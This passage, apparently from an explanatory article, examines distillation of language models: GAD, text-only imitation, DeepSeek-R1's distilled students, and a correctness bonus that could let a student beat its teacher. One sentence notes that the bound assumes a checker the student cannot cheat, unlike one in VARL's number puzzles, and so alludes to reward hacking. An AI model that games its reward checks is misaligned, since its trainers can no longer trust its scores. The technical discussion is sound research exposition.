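GAD can't reveal the teacher's hidden reasoning, but the student could develop its own by reasoning first and showing the discriminator only its answer. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning led to high-scoring answers. This helps only if the discriminator can recognise a good answer, and GAD gained little in the maths tests where the student reasoned first. The main GAD experiments hardly test this limit, because their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answers without a separate reasoning phase.

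### Does imitation transfer style or skill?

Results from 2025 seem to contradict the False Promise study. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student distilled from R1 solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 47.0% for the same base model after reinforcement learning without distillation. Distilled students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5% and 69.7%.

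*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that the s1 model, trained on only 1,000 examples, beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition maths. OpenThoughts, the public dataset that Zhang and colleagues drew on, is much larger. It contains 114,000 examples with R1's reasoning, and a later version has 1.2 million.

These students learned by SeqKD from text alone, as ChatGPT's imitators had. But Gudibande and colleagues had fine-tuned fairly weak base models on general conversations, then tested them on knowledge and skills that those conversations barely covered. The later studies fine-tuned mostly stronger base models on detailed reasoning and tested them on the kind of problem they had trained on.

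The tests also measure different things. A student that never learned what year a bridge opened can't work it out, but it may be able to work out a maths problem, and the teacher's reasoning shows it how.

The two positions are compatible. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the s1 examples probably trained a strong model to use mathematics it had already learned. The False Promise study similarly argues that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge from its pretraining. Small students trained on the same examples did poorly, which also fits this explanation.

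DeepSeek's comparison suggests that demonstrations can do more than that. The base model trained with reinforcement learning scored 25.6 points below the distilled student. R1's text seems to have taught the student methods that the base model hadn't found by trial and error, plausibly because trial and error had limited reach. Good demonstrations can transfer skill, but only if the corpus contains them, and GAD's chatbot corpus contains few.

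### Can the student exceed its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues describe imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the models they copy. GAD's objective sets a similar bound because the ideal score that Ma and colleagues derive has no term for whether an answer is correct.

A student can still beat its teacher's average accuracy by being more consistent. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a teacher gets 70 right 80% of the time and the other 30 right 20% of the time, for an average accuracy of 62%. A student that always gave the teacher's most common answer could score 70%, but it would fail on all 30 problems that the teacher usually gets wrong.

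To go further, the reward needs some information about correctness. The simplest addition is a bonus $\lambda$ for a correct answer. With an ideal discriminator, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the student would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[\log p_T(y\mid x)-\log p_S(y\mid x)+\lambda\,c(y)\big],$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The best student is then

$$p_S(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_T(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda c(y)}.$$

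With $\lambda = 2$, if the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, the student solves it 76% of the time. If the teacher solves it 1% of the time, the student reaches 7%. If the teacher never solves it, neither does the student, because the likeness term rules out anything the teacher would never write. The calculation also assumes a check that the student can't cheat, unlike the one in VARL's number puzzles.

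Reinforcement learning after distillation has produced large gains. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists models made by further training R1's distilled students with rewards for correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, the best models raised the score from 28.9% to 43.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 55.5% to 69.8% at 7 billion, and from 72.6% to 79.7% at 32 billion. DeepSeek had reported 79.8% for R1, so the largest student roughly matched its much bigger teacher on this one test.

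Having the teacher mark the student's answers might also let the student surpass the teacher, since checking a solution can be easier than finding one. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, however, the students trained with rubrics stayed below their teachers' average in maths.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which partly repeats the advice of 2023. Both are easier to apply in maths and programming than in most of what people ask a chatbot. There, a student would need another source of judgement, such as people, to surpass its teacher.
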